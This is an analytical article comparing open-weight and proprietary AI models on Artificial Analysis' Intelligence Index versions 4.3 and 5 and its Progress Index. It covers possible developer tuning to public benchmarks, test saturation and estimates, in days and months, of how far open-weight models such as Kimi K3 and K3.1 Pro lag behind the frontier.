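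Version 4.3 dropped τ³-Banking and added AutomationBench-AA, which the software company Zapier developed. In this test, a model works in simulated versions of business programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It earns credit for each objective it completes, but gets zero for a task if it breaks any of the task's prohibitions. Artificial Analysis runs 657 tasks that Zapier has never published. The other change replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 harder tasks.

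Artificial Analysis (2026) made the largest changes in v5, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR left the index, and two new tests took up 30 percent of it:

- FrontierCode 2.0, by the software company Cognition, has 132 private tasks in real open-source projects. The model has to make a change that the project's maintainers would accept. Tests and a language model check the work, and the attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check.
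- Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 public tasks taken from research in fields such as biology, physics and engineering. The format and the all-or-nothing grading are the same as in Terminal-Bench.

Version 5 also revised three older tests. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 cleaned-up questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, replaced Humanity's Last Exam. AA-Omniscience shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000. CritPt now has only its 40 hardest problems, and models can run Python while solving them.

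Private tests vary in how private they are. In CritPt, only the solutions are private. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to those servers. A developer that saved the requests would have the tasks, but not the answers or the grading criteria.

### K3 on private office work

K3's first result on AA-Briefcase came out in July, before the test was part of the index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 91 tasks in four fictional business projects, each lasting several weeks. The model gets folders of spreadsheets, emails, interview transcripts, board papers and exported chat messages. It has up to 500 turns, without internet access, to produce files such as a presentation or a financial analysis.

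Language models grade those files by checking each submission against a list of pass-or-fail criteria and by comparing pairs of submissions on quality of analysis and on presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the two sets of grades into a single Elo rating by treating the pass rates as if they were the results of head-to-head matches.

K3 ranked second of all models with a rating of 1543, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 1347. Artificial Analysis reported that K3 met 51 percent of the criteria, compared with 56 percent for Fable 5 and 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's analysis was about as good as Fable 5's. Its weak point was presentation, where it was rated 1471, compared with 1660 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

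Three days later, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) rated Opus 5 at 1720, well ahead of both. Opus 5 did especially well on analysis, where it scored 2016 and K3 scored 1754. At medium effort, Opus 5's overall rating was 1470, below K3's.

OpenAI has published the tasks in GDPval-AA. If Moonshot trained K3 on them, K3 should do worse against its rivals on AA-Briefcase than on GDPval-AA, because it could not have seen the AA-Briefcase tasks.

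| Model | GDPval-AA v2 (public) | AA-Briefcase (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1861 | 1720 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1760 | 1574 |
| Kimi K3 | 1668 | 1543 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1600 | 1347 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1190 | 816 |

K3 trailed Opus 5 by slightly less on the private test, AA-Briefcase (177 points), than on GDPval-AA (193 points). Its deficit to Fable 5 shrank from 92 points on GDPval-AA to 31 on AA-Briefcase, and its lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 68 to 196. The two scales are not identical, so small differences mean little, but these results don't suggest that K3's office skills depended on having seen the questions. K3 also had the highest score on Zapier's unpublished tasks when Artificial Analysis tested it in July.

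The office-work tests explain little of the growth in Opus 5's lead from three points to seven. GDPval-AA contributed 1.9 points to the lead in August. In September its weight was halved and it contributed about one point, while AA-Briefcase added 1.3, for a total of about 2.3.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably explains more of the change. With the v4.3 weights, K3's known scores add up to 40.8 of its 44 points. The remaining 3.2 points must come from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GDP.pdf, each weighted at 10 percent, so K3's percentages on the two tests must add up to about 32. Opus 5 scored 49 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone. Even if the estimate is off by ten points, K3 was well behind on the harder tasks, though it had trailed by only four percentage points on the older ones.

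### The successors under version 5

Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on 23 October. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it scored 55 on v4.3, 11 points more than K3. Schock (2026) reports a score of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*. The gap between the two companies' newest models was again three points, as in August.

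It stayed there for four days. On v5, Opus 5.5 again scored 58, but K3.1 Pro scored 46.

| Model | v4.3 | v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not yet released | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | – | 32 |

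K3.1 Pro was not yet an open-weight model on the day v5 came out. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot had promised the weights for 4 November, and Artificial Analysis' page still listed the model as proprietary. Among models that people could already download, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest, at 32. The best open-weight model was therefore 26 points behind Opus 5.5, or 12 points behind if K3.1 Pro was counted as open. The weights appeared on 4 November on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

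In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 65, which put K3.1 Pro 19 points behind the leader. The comparison with Opus 5.5 is still more useful for judging the new tests, because both models have scores on the old and new versions.

The drop from 55 to 46 could have several causes. Moonshot might have tuned its models to public tests, so that they did worse once more of the index was secret. The old tests might have been saturated, which hid an existing difference. Or v5 might include tasks that K3.1 Pro does badly.

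### Tuning to public tests

The crudest way to tune a model to a test is to train it on the published questions and answers. A more common way, which is harder to object to, is to train it on many tasks of the same kind. Both raise the model's score more than they raise its general ability. Artificial Analysis did not accuse Moonshot of either.

The v5 results show where K3.1 Pro lost its 12 points to Opus 5.5. Each row gives the difference in percentage points multiplied by the test's weight. In an article that counted K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, Artificial Analysis named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the best open-weight model on FrontierCode, at 28 percent. K3.1 Pro therefore scored no more than 28 percent on that test.

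| Test | Private | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | no | 59 | 34 | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | no | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | yes | 46 | 28 or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt, hard problems | yes | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
| Other half of the index | mostly | – | – | about 0.9 or less |
| Total | | 58 | 46 | 12 |

More than half of the gap, 6.85 points, comes from two public tests. K3.1 Pro trailed by 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond and 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 16 on the private CritPt problems. The two models were nearly level on the remaining half of the index, which is mostly private. Test secrecy is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because it would have produced the widest gaps on the private tests.

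The private share rose from 45 percent in v4.3 to 60 percent in v5, and FrontierCode accounts for all of that increase. Any effect of the added secrecy must therefore lie within FrontierCode's part of the gap, which is 2.7 points if K3.1 Pro scored 28 percent and would be 6.9 points if it had failed every task.

A public test can still be unfamiliar to a model if it came out after the model's training ended. Terminal-Bench-Science was in its first release, version 0.1, so it may have been as unfamiliar to K3.1 Pro as a secret test. HLE-Diamond's questions, though, are revised versions of ones that had been public since 2025, so a model tuned to Humanity's Last Exam should have done well on them.

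Coding gives the best evidence for some tuning. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67 percent, but was at least 18 percentage points behind Opus 5.5 on the private FrontierCode. K3.1 Pro's predecessor had probably solved less than a third of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September. If Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro on many similar tasks, one would expect an improvement that large within two months on a public test that counts toward a well-known index. But Terminal-Bench checks only whether a program works, while FrontierCode also checks whether a maintainer would want the code. A model could be excellent at the first and mediocre at the second without any tuning.

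AA-Omniscience provides a small check for one crude form of tuning, memorizing published answers. In the new edition, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 of the original 6,000 questions that it had published, along with questions that had become too easy. If many models had memorized the answers, their scores should have dropped noticeably. Scores fell by two points on average on the test's own scale, and the median change was only 0.6. Artificial Analysis did not report the change separately for open-weight models.

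### Saturation

Strong models' scores are closer together when a test contains many questions that all of them can answer. The new edition of CritPt, for example, leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, Opus 5.5 got 61 percent and K3.1 Pro got 45, a difference of 16 points. If both models also solved the 30 easy problems every time, their scores on the full set would be 78 and 69, a difference of nine points, with no change in either model's ability at physics.

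Scores across the index are more spread out on v5 than on v4.3. Opus 5.5 led its predecessor, Opus 5, by seven points on v4.3 and by 14 on v5. The gaps between effort levels of the same model also grew. The gap between low and max effort went from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A model has the same training at every effort level, so tuning can't easily explain the wider gaps between effort levels.

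These examples suggest that v5 widens gaps by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. The three-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 would then have grown to five or six points. It might even have grown to eight, since a published gap of three can mean a true gap of up to four. The actual gap on v5 was 12 points, so this general widening probably explains about half of it.

Saturation can't explain the rest of the change, as GPT-6 Astra's scores show. K3.1 Pro was two points ahead of Astra on v4.3 but 11 points behind on v5. A saturated test can make a large difference look small, but it can't put the weaker model ahead. Scores on most of the tests dropped after v4.3 weren't near the ceiling either. K3 did score 88.7 percent on AA-LCR, but that test made up only 5 percent of the index. On SciCode, K3 scored just 59.5 percent, although a test with faulty questions can stop separating models well below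 100 percent, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* page now lists SciCode as "under review".

### Harder and different tasks

Opus 5.5 kept its score of 58 on v5 and GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, but the models below them fell. This split is clearest on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the three best models scored between 58 and 63 percent, K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent, and most open-weight models scored less than 10 percent.

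One reason may be that long tasks with all-or-nothing grading magnify small differences in reliability, so two models that seem almost equal on short tasks can score very differently on long ones. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 61 percent of such tasks (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), while a model that is 98 percent reliable will finish only 36 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, since real models can notice and repair their mistakes.

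That can't be the whole explanation, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 has the same all-or-nothing grading and K3.1 Pro came first on it. Artificial Analysis runs it with the same agent program as Terminal-Bench-Science, so the two differ mainly in subject. K3.1 Pro seems to be excellent at programming and system administration but to have less knowledge of how scientists work. Its low score on HLE-Diamond fits with this, since those questions test only academic knowledge and reasoning, without tools or a long chain of actions. K3.1 Pro accepts images, so it did not lose points merely because 272 of the 1,000 questions include one.

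Of the causes that the published scores support, the change in tasks widened the gap most. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science contribute at least 6.45 points to the gap of 12, and neither was in the index before 27 October. Their 30 percent of the weight came from GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and half of GDP.pdf. Opus 5.5 was only three points ahead in total on v4.3, so its lead on those four can't have been large. Saturation also contributed to the wider gap, and tuning may have contributed in coding.

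The tests in v4.3 are closer to the needs of a company that wants spreadsheets, reports and routine automation, and K3.1 Pro did nearly as well as Opus 5.5 on them. v5 is more relevant to a laboratory that wants a model to carry out research, though a different choice of science tests could have changed K3.1 Pro's v5 score by several points in either direction.

### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis revises the Intelligence Index often, which keeps it useful for choosing a model but makes it poorly suited to tracking progress over time. When v5 came out, Artificial Analysis rescored only recent models, so older ones had no scores on the new version. The website Globaia therefore had to switch its chart of AI progress since 2023 from the index to another source.

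Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index with v5 to solve this problem. It says the index measures capability on one scale that stays consistent over time, so that people can compare models released years apart. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams, according to *Methodology*, in which the research group Epoch AI explains its own similar index.

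The method estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, assumes that a model's score on a test rises roughly in a straight line with ability, except near the bottom and the top of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore belongs to a family of models that use an S-shaped curve:

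expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates models. If C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. This method can place two models on the same scale even if they have no test in common, as long as other models link their tests.

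On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, K3 scored 85 percent and Opus 5 scored 89. If a is 1, K3's capability is 1.73 units above the test's difficulty and Opus 5's is 2.09 above it, a difference of 0.36. Opus 5 scored 49 percent on version 4.0, so that version is 2.13 units harder. The curve predicts that K3 would score 40 percent on it. The gap would grow from four percentage points to nine, but the difference in capability would still be 0.36 units, so an index based on capability would have stayed the same when Artificial Analysis changed the test.

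K3's actual score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was probably below 40, judging by its total on v4.3, so the method would slightly lower its estimate of K3's capability. New tests can therefore still change a model's position on the Progress Index, but only by revealing something about the model that the old tests missed, not merely by being harder.

Another weakness of item response theory is that it describes each model with a single capability number, C, which implies that a stronger model is stronger on every test, apart from chance. K3.1 Pro leads all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trails far behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, so no single value of C can fit both results. The Progress Index gives it a value between those the two results suggest.

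The index uses results from all of Artificial Analysis' evaluations, and its charts on the company's *AI Trends* page show each model at its best effort level. The company now uses it for charts that cover several years, including one comparing open-weight and proprietary models, and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models.

K3.1 Pro does better on the Progress Index than its 12-point deficit on v5 suggests. EconoTimes' December article *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reports that on the Progress Index the model reached the level of a proprietary American model within 93 days. The two results are compatible because proprietary models improved so fast that autumn. Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5 and scores 14 points more on v5. K3.1 Pro scores 46, two points more than Opus 5, which led the index in August.

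## How far behind open-weight models are, in months and on other tests

Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by three points on one version of the Intelligence Index and by 12 on the next. Analysts who want a figure that depends less on the scale usually measure the lag, which is the time between a proprietary model first reaching a given level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of the variation comes from how the analysts counted.

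### K3's lag, worked out

K3 scored 57 on version 4.1 of the index. Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June and scored 60, was the first proprietary model to score at least 57. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5, and published the weights on 27 July. People who wanted to download a model of this level therefore waited 48 days after Fable 5 came out.

That figure depends on a single index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56, and a difference of one point could easily be due to chance. If Opus 4.8 counts as K3's equal, the lag rises to 60 days. Artificial Analysis also called K3 comparable to GPT-5.5, which is even older.

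| Reference model | Released (2026) | Days to K3's launch | Days to K3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 37 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 49 | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 84 | 95 |

Counting from Fable 5 favors K3, which only had to beat the models that came before Fable 5 and never matched Fable 5's own score. This rule assigns the same lag to an open-weight model that has barely passed the old leader and one that has almost caught the new leader.

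The measured lag also depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied the same rule to Artificial Analysis' Progress Index and found that K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. That is the time since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. On a leaderboard for building websites, K3 ranked first at launch, so it had no lag there.

Someone choosing a model may care more about how long it will take before they can download one as good as a particular proprietary model. For Opus 5 it took 103 days, though nobody could have known that when it came out on 24 July. K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on both v4.3 and v5, became downloadable on 4 November.

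Changing the tests also affects lags less than gaps in points. On v4.3, K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so its lag, counted from the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, is 43 days. On v5, Astra scored well above K3.1 Pro and Opus 5 slightly below it, so the lag, counted from the first days of September, is about two months. From v4.3 to v5, K3.1 Pro's points deficit to Opus 5.5 quadrupled, but its lag grew by only about half.

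### The gap moves in steps

The gap between the best open-weight and proprietary models changes in jumps, when somebody releases a better model. In April, for example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 three days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave K2.6 a score of 54 on version 4.0, level with a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The best proprietary models had scored 57 until GPT-5.5 scored 60, so the gap grew from three points on 22 April to six the next day.

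| Date (2026) | What happened | Version | Best open-weight | Best proprietary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Kimi K2.5 | v4.0 | 47 | 51 | 4 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | v4.0 | 54 | 57 | 3 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | v4.0 | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | v4.1 | 44 | 60 | 16 |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | v4.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | v4.1 | 51 | 61 | 10 |
| 27 July | Kimi K3's weights | v4.1 | 57 | 61 | 4 |
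| 6 August | new graders | v4.1.1 | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | v4.1.1 | 60 | 66 | 6 |

The row for 9 June uses v4.1 scores, although Artificial Analysis introduced that version a week later. Part of the jump from six points to 16 comes from the new tests, because K2.6's score fell from 54 to 44 when the version changed. WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) lists two other open-weight models at 44 in June, MiniMax's M3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so three Chinese developers had models at 44 before GLM-5.2.

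Within v4.1 alone, the gap narrowed from 16 points to four in seven weeks. GLM-5.2 reduced it by seven points and K3 by six, while Opus 5 widened it by one. A trend line through those weeks would have shown open-weight models taking the lead in August.

A figure for a single day can therefore be out of date almost at once. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put the best open-weight model three points behind the leader in a chart dated 1 September. Fable 5.1 came out that day and doubled the gap. Mozilla supports open-source software and has an interest in the comparison, but it added that the gap "resets every release cycle".

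### Lags over several years

To track the lag from 2024 onwards, Raschka compared the date each major open-weight model's weights came out with the date the public could first use a proprietary model that scored at least as high on the Progress Index.

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
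| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline in the lag. K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag in the table, but more than two years earlier, Llama 3.1's was only a week longer. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had a lag almost three times as long as K3.1 Pro's. Claude Fable 5.2, the proprietary leader, scored 368 on the index, K3.1 Pro 337 and Ergo 323.

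The three-month lag often quoted for K3.1 Pro is the same measurement taken later. The lag was 64 days when the weights were released and had grown to 93 days by 3 December, 29 days later, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag grows by one day every day until a new open-weight leader reduces it, so a model's lag is smallest at release.

The lag followed a different course on the older Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an interactive chart by yaroslavvb, tracked 324 open-weight models up to the summer of 2026. The lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 reached the level of Claude 3 Opus. It then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months, with a low of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The chart includes only the 23 models that beat every earlier open-weight model, so it shows how close the best releases came, not how far behind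 open-weight models were on a typical day.

### Epoch AI's four months

Epoch AI averages the lag over many days instead of picking particular releases. It scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which works much like the Progress Index, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The two dates were on average four months apart. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

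The word "significantly" shortens the lag. An ECI score is an estimate that would change slightly with a different selection of test results. Edwards and Emberson simulated this by drawing many random samples from the results, with some results repeated and others left out, and recalculating the index each time. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they instead required the open-weight model's score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag grew from four months to six.

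The lenient rule reasonably avoids calling one model better when the difference might be noise. But it also makes open-weight models look closer when data are poor, because a model that has taken fewer tests has a less certain score, which makes 5 percent easier to reach. Someone deciding whether an open-weight model can replace a proprietary one should probably use the six-month figure.

Before this study, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so its average rose slightly in early 2026. K3 and GLM-5.3 came out after the study ended, and by 1 September the difference had shrunk to five ECI points, according to Mozilla. Proprietary models then improved. The highest ECI score was about 161 in June, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

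### One model, five answers

GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model for the six weeks before K3's weights came out. Several groups tested it independently, and their results show how much a model's apparent lag depends on the test. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it similar to GPT-5.2 in overall capability and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. SemiAnalysis placed it just above GPT-5.2 on tests of coding and other agentic work. In a table that Epoch AI published around the time of GLM-5.2's release, it scored 152.7 on the ECI, slightly below the 153.4 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached the previous November.

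| Test | Comparable proprietary model | Its release | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| SemiAnalysis, agentic work | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| ECI, comparing scores directly | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 6.9 months |

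GLM-5.2's lag was twice as long on the ECI as on the Intelligence Index. The models released between November and March were close in ability, so a small difference in how a test ranks them moves the reference date by months. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 are only three points apart on the ECI, while the uncertainty range for GLM-5.2's score is more than ten points wide.

The gap also seems to depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle, covers about 110 results from 17 tests. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch AI suggests, plausibly, that this is because developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests. Ihle's analysis came out before K3, though, and K3's results on office work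 did not follow this pattern.

Ihle also found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, whereas yaroslavvb's chart shows the smallest lag in April 2026. Eight of Ihle's 17 tests were private, while most of the Intelligence Index was public at the time. Tuning models to public tests could cause this disagreement, but so could differences in the subjects tested.

### Cybersecurity, furniture and long tasks

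Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity are somewhat longer than those for general ability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute found a shorter lag. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like proprietary models from four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

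The estimate that people now quote most comes from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October. It uses a version of the ECI that includes only cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model with 160 points, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

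The estimate of six to seven months is for mid-October, seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out on 25 August. GLM-5.3 was 4.1 months behind GPT-5.5 and 5.7 months behind GPT-5.4 when measured to that release date. The British and American estimates are therefore closer than they look. Neither gives a separate figure for K3.

Open-weight models also lag by different amounts on more ordinary skills. Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, and its *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months. In another experiment, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. The leading proprietary models did best on coding and data analysis and fell short on tasks that needed broader judgement. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

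The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for K3. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data for earlier models and estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind proprietary models, which could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Its reference point was Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February with a horizon of about 12 hours, so the estimate leaves out the proprietary models that K3 competed with.

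### K3 on other leaderboards

K3's best independent result came from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In its Frontend Code Arena, developers judge websites and user interfaces that the models built. The news site Forkast reported ratings of 1679 for K3, 1631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1618 for GPT-5.6 Sol at K3's launch. If these work like ordinary Elo ratings, voters would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. K3 came first in six of the seven categories of website work.

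Developers voting this way judge what they can see, such as layout and whether the buttons work. Their votes are weaker evidence of whether the code would be easy to maintain or how the model would handle a large existing program. On FrontierSWE, which uses real requests from software projects, K3 scored 81.2 and Fable 5 scored 86.6.

SemiAnalysis tested K3 on a wider range of agentic work in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which combined four tests with equal weight. Two, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking, were also in the Intelligence Index at the time. The others were BrowseComp-Plus, which tests web research, and DeepSWE, which tests software engineering. K3's combined score was higher than Fable 5's, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They explained that Anthropic had built better products around its model and that benchmarks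 are an imperfect substitute for real work.

Moonshot's own results fall between these. It published scores on 35 tests, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. This agrees with Moonshot's admission that K3 trailed Fable 5 overall. The count is less informative about Sol, because Moonshot chose the tests and K3 could have won narrowly on many while losing badly on a few.

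Developers' figures also tend to differ from independent ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot reported 88.3 percent for K3 and 88.8 for Sol at launch, while Artificial Analysis measured 85.0 for K3. The agent program, the time limits and the number of attempts can affect such a score. A difference of three points is as large as the gap between K3 and Opus 5 on the August index, so comparing one model's score from its developer with the other's from an independent tester is of little use.

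K3 did worse at work that depends on long documents and presentation. Mozilla lists professional knowledge work, accuracy over very long texts and conversational polish as areas where proprietary models were still ahead. Moonshot concedes the weakness in conversational polish. K3 did win on tests of writing whole programs, handling spreadsheets and searching the web, but most of those results came from developers themselves.

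In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted that K3 was second on another combined index, by the testing company Vals AI. Based on the early results, Lambert estimated that open-weight models' lag had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a previous six to nine months that was itself debated. That estimate fits the 95 days on the Progress Index better than the 48 days on the Intelligence Index.

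### Do new kinds of model reopen the gap?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. A leading laboratory finds a new way to make models useful and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out what it did and copy it, which closes the gap until the next discovery. To test this, the researchers divided the history of language models into three eras and gave each era its own tests, because models were scoring near the maximum on the older ones. They set the best score in each era to 100 and scaled the others relative to it.

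The first era was about making models larger. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The second began on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 closed the gap after 8.5 months. The third era, that of agents, began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later.

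These figures support both parts of the argument. Each new kind of model reopened a gap, and open-weight developers closed it in about half the time they had needed to close the previous one. If the pattern held, they would catch up with the first model of a fourth era in two and a half months.

Three cases are weak evidence of a pattern, however, and the third depends on which model starts the era. SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 because most experts considered it the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the firm's own tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is well over half of 8.5 months.

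The first model of an era is also easier to match than the current leader, because the frontier can advance even without a new kind of model. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average during the third era, compared with every 213 days in the first. By the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The methods can give very different lags for the same models. The Progress Index puts R1's lag at 130 days, counted from o1-preview, while SemiAnalysis counts from the same day and gets 8.5 months. The Progress Index required R1 only to beat the models before o1-preview, whereas SemiAnalysis counted until an open-weight model had matched OpenAI's.

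One argument for lasting convergence is that open-weight models are improving faster and will catch up. In Mozilla's fit to METR's data, their time horizons doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for proprietary models. If both trends continued, the remaining gap, a factor of 1.74, would close in about 11 months. Another argument is that long leads have become rare. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, and that no later model had led for much more than three months.

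Neither piece of evidence is strong. Mozilla's trends include no proprietary model from the summer or autumn of 2026, when progress was especially fast. Short leads show that the leading companies keep overtaking one another, and in 2026 the models that took the lead on the Intelligence Index were all proprietary. The average lag Epoch AI reported did not shrink between its two studies.

The other form of the argument is that open models don't have to catch up. In *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, Lorica (2026) accepts that proprietary models still lead on difficult tasks and that the gap is about four months. But Lorica, who admits a bias toward open source, argues that a lead of this size stops mattering once a cheaper model can do the job. An investor quoted by Axios expected open models to eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests, with the other 5 percent going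 to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Usage figures give this some support. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many different models, and eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Mozilla. But OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models, and its figures don't include companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Lambert replies in Interconnects that the set of useful tasks keeps growing. Once an open-weight model can do a task, the price of that task falls, but by then the best proprietary models can do something more valuable, and many people will pay for it. His account seems to describe 2026 better. K3 could do most of what April's leading models could do, and three months earlier customers had been paying proprietary prices for that work. During those months, Anthropic and OpenAI were selling models that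 could do more. Lambert could be right about where the most valuable 5 percent of requests go even if Lorica is right about the other 95 percent.

### Models that nobody can compare

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Developers also have models they have not released, or offer only to selected customers. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may understate the lag for the same reason.

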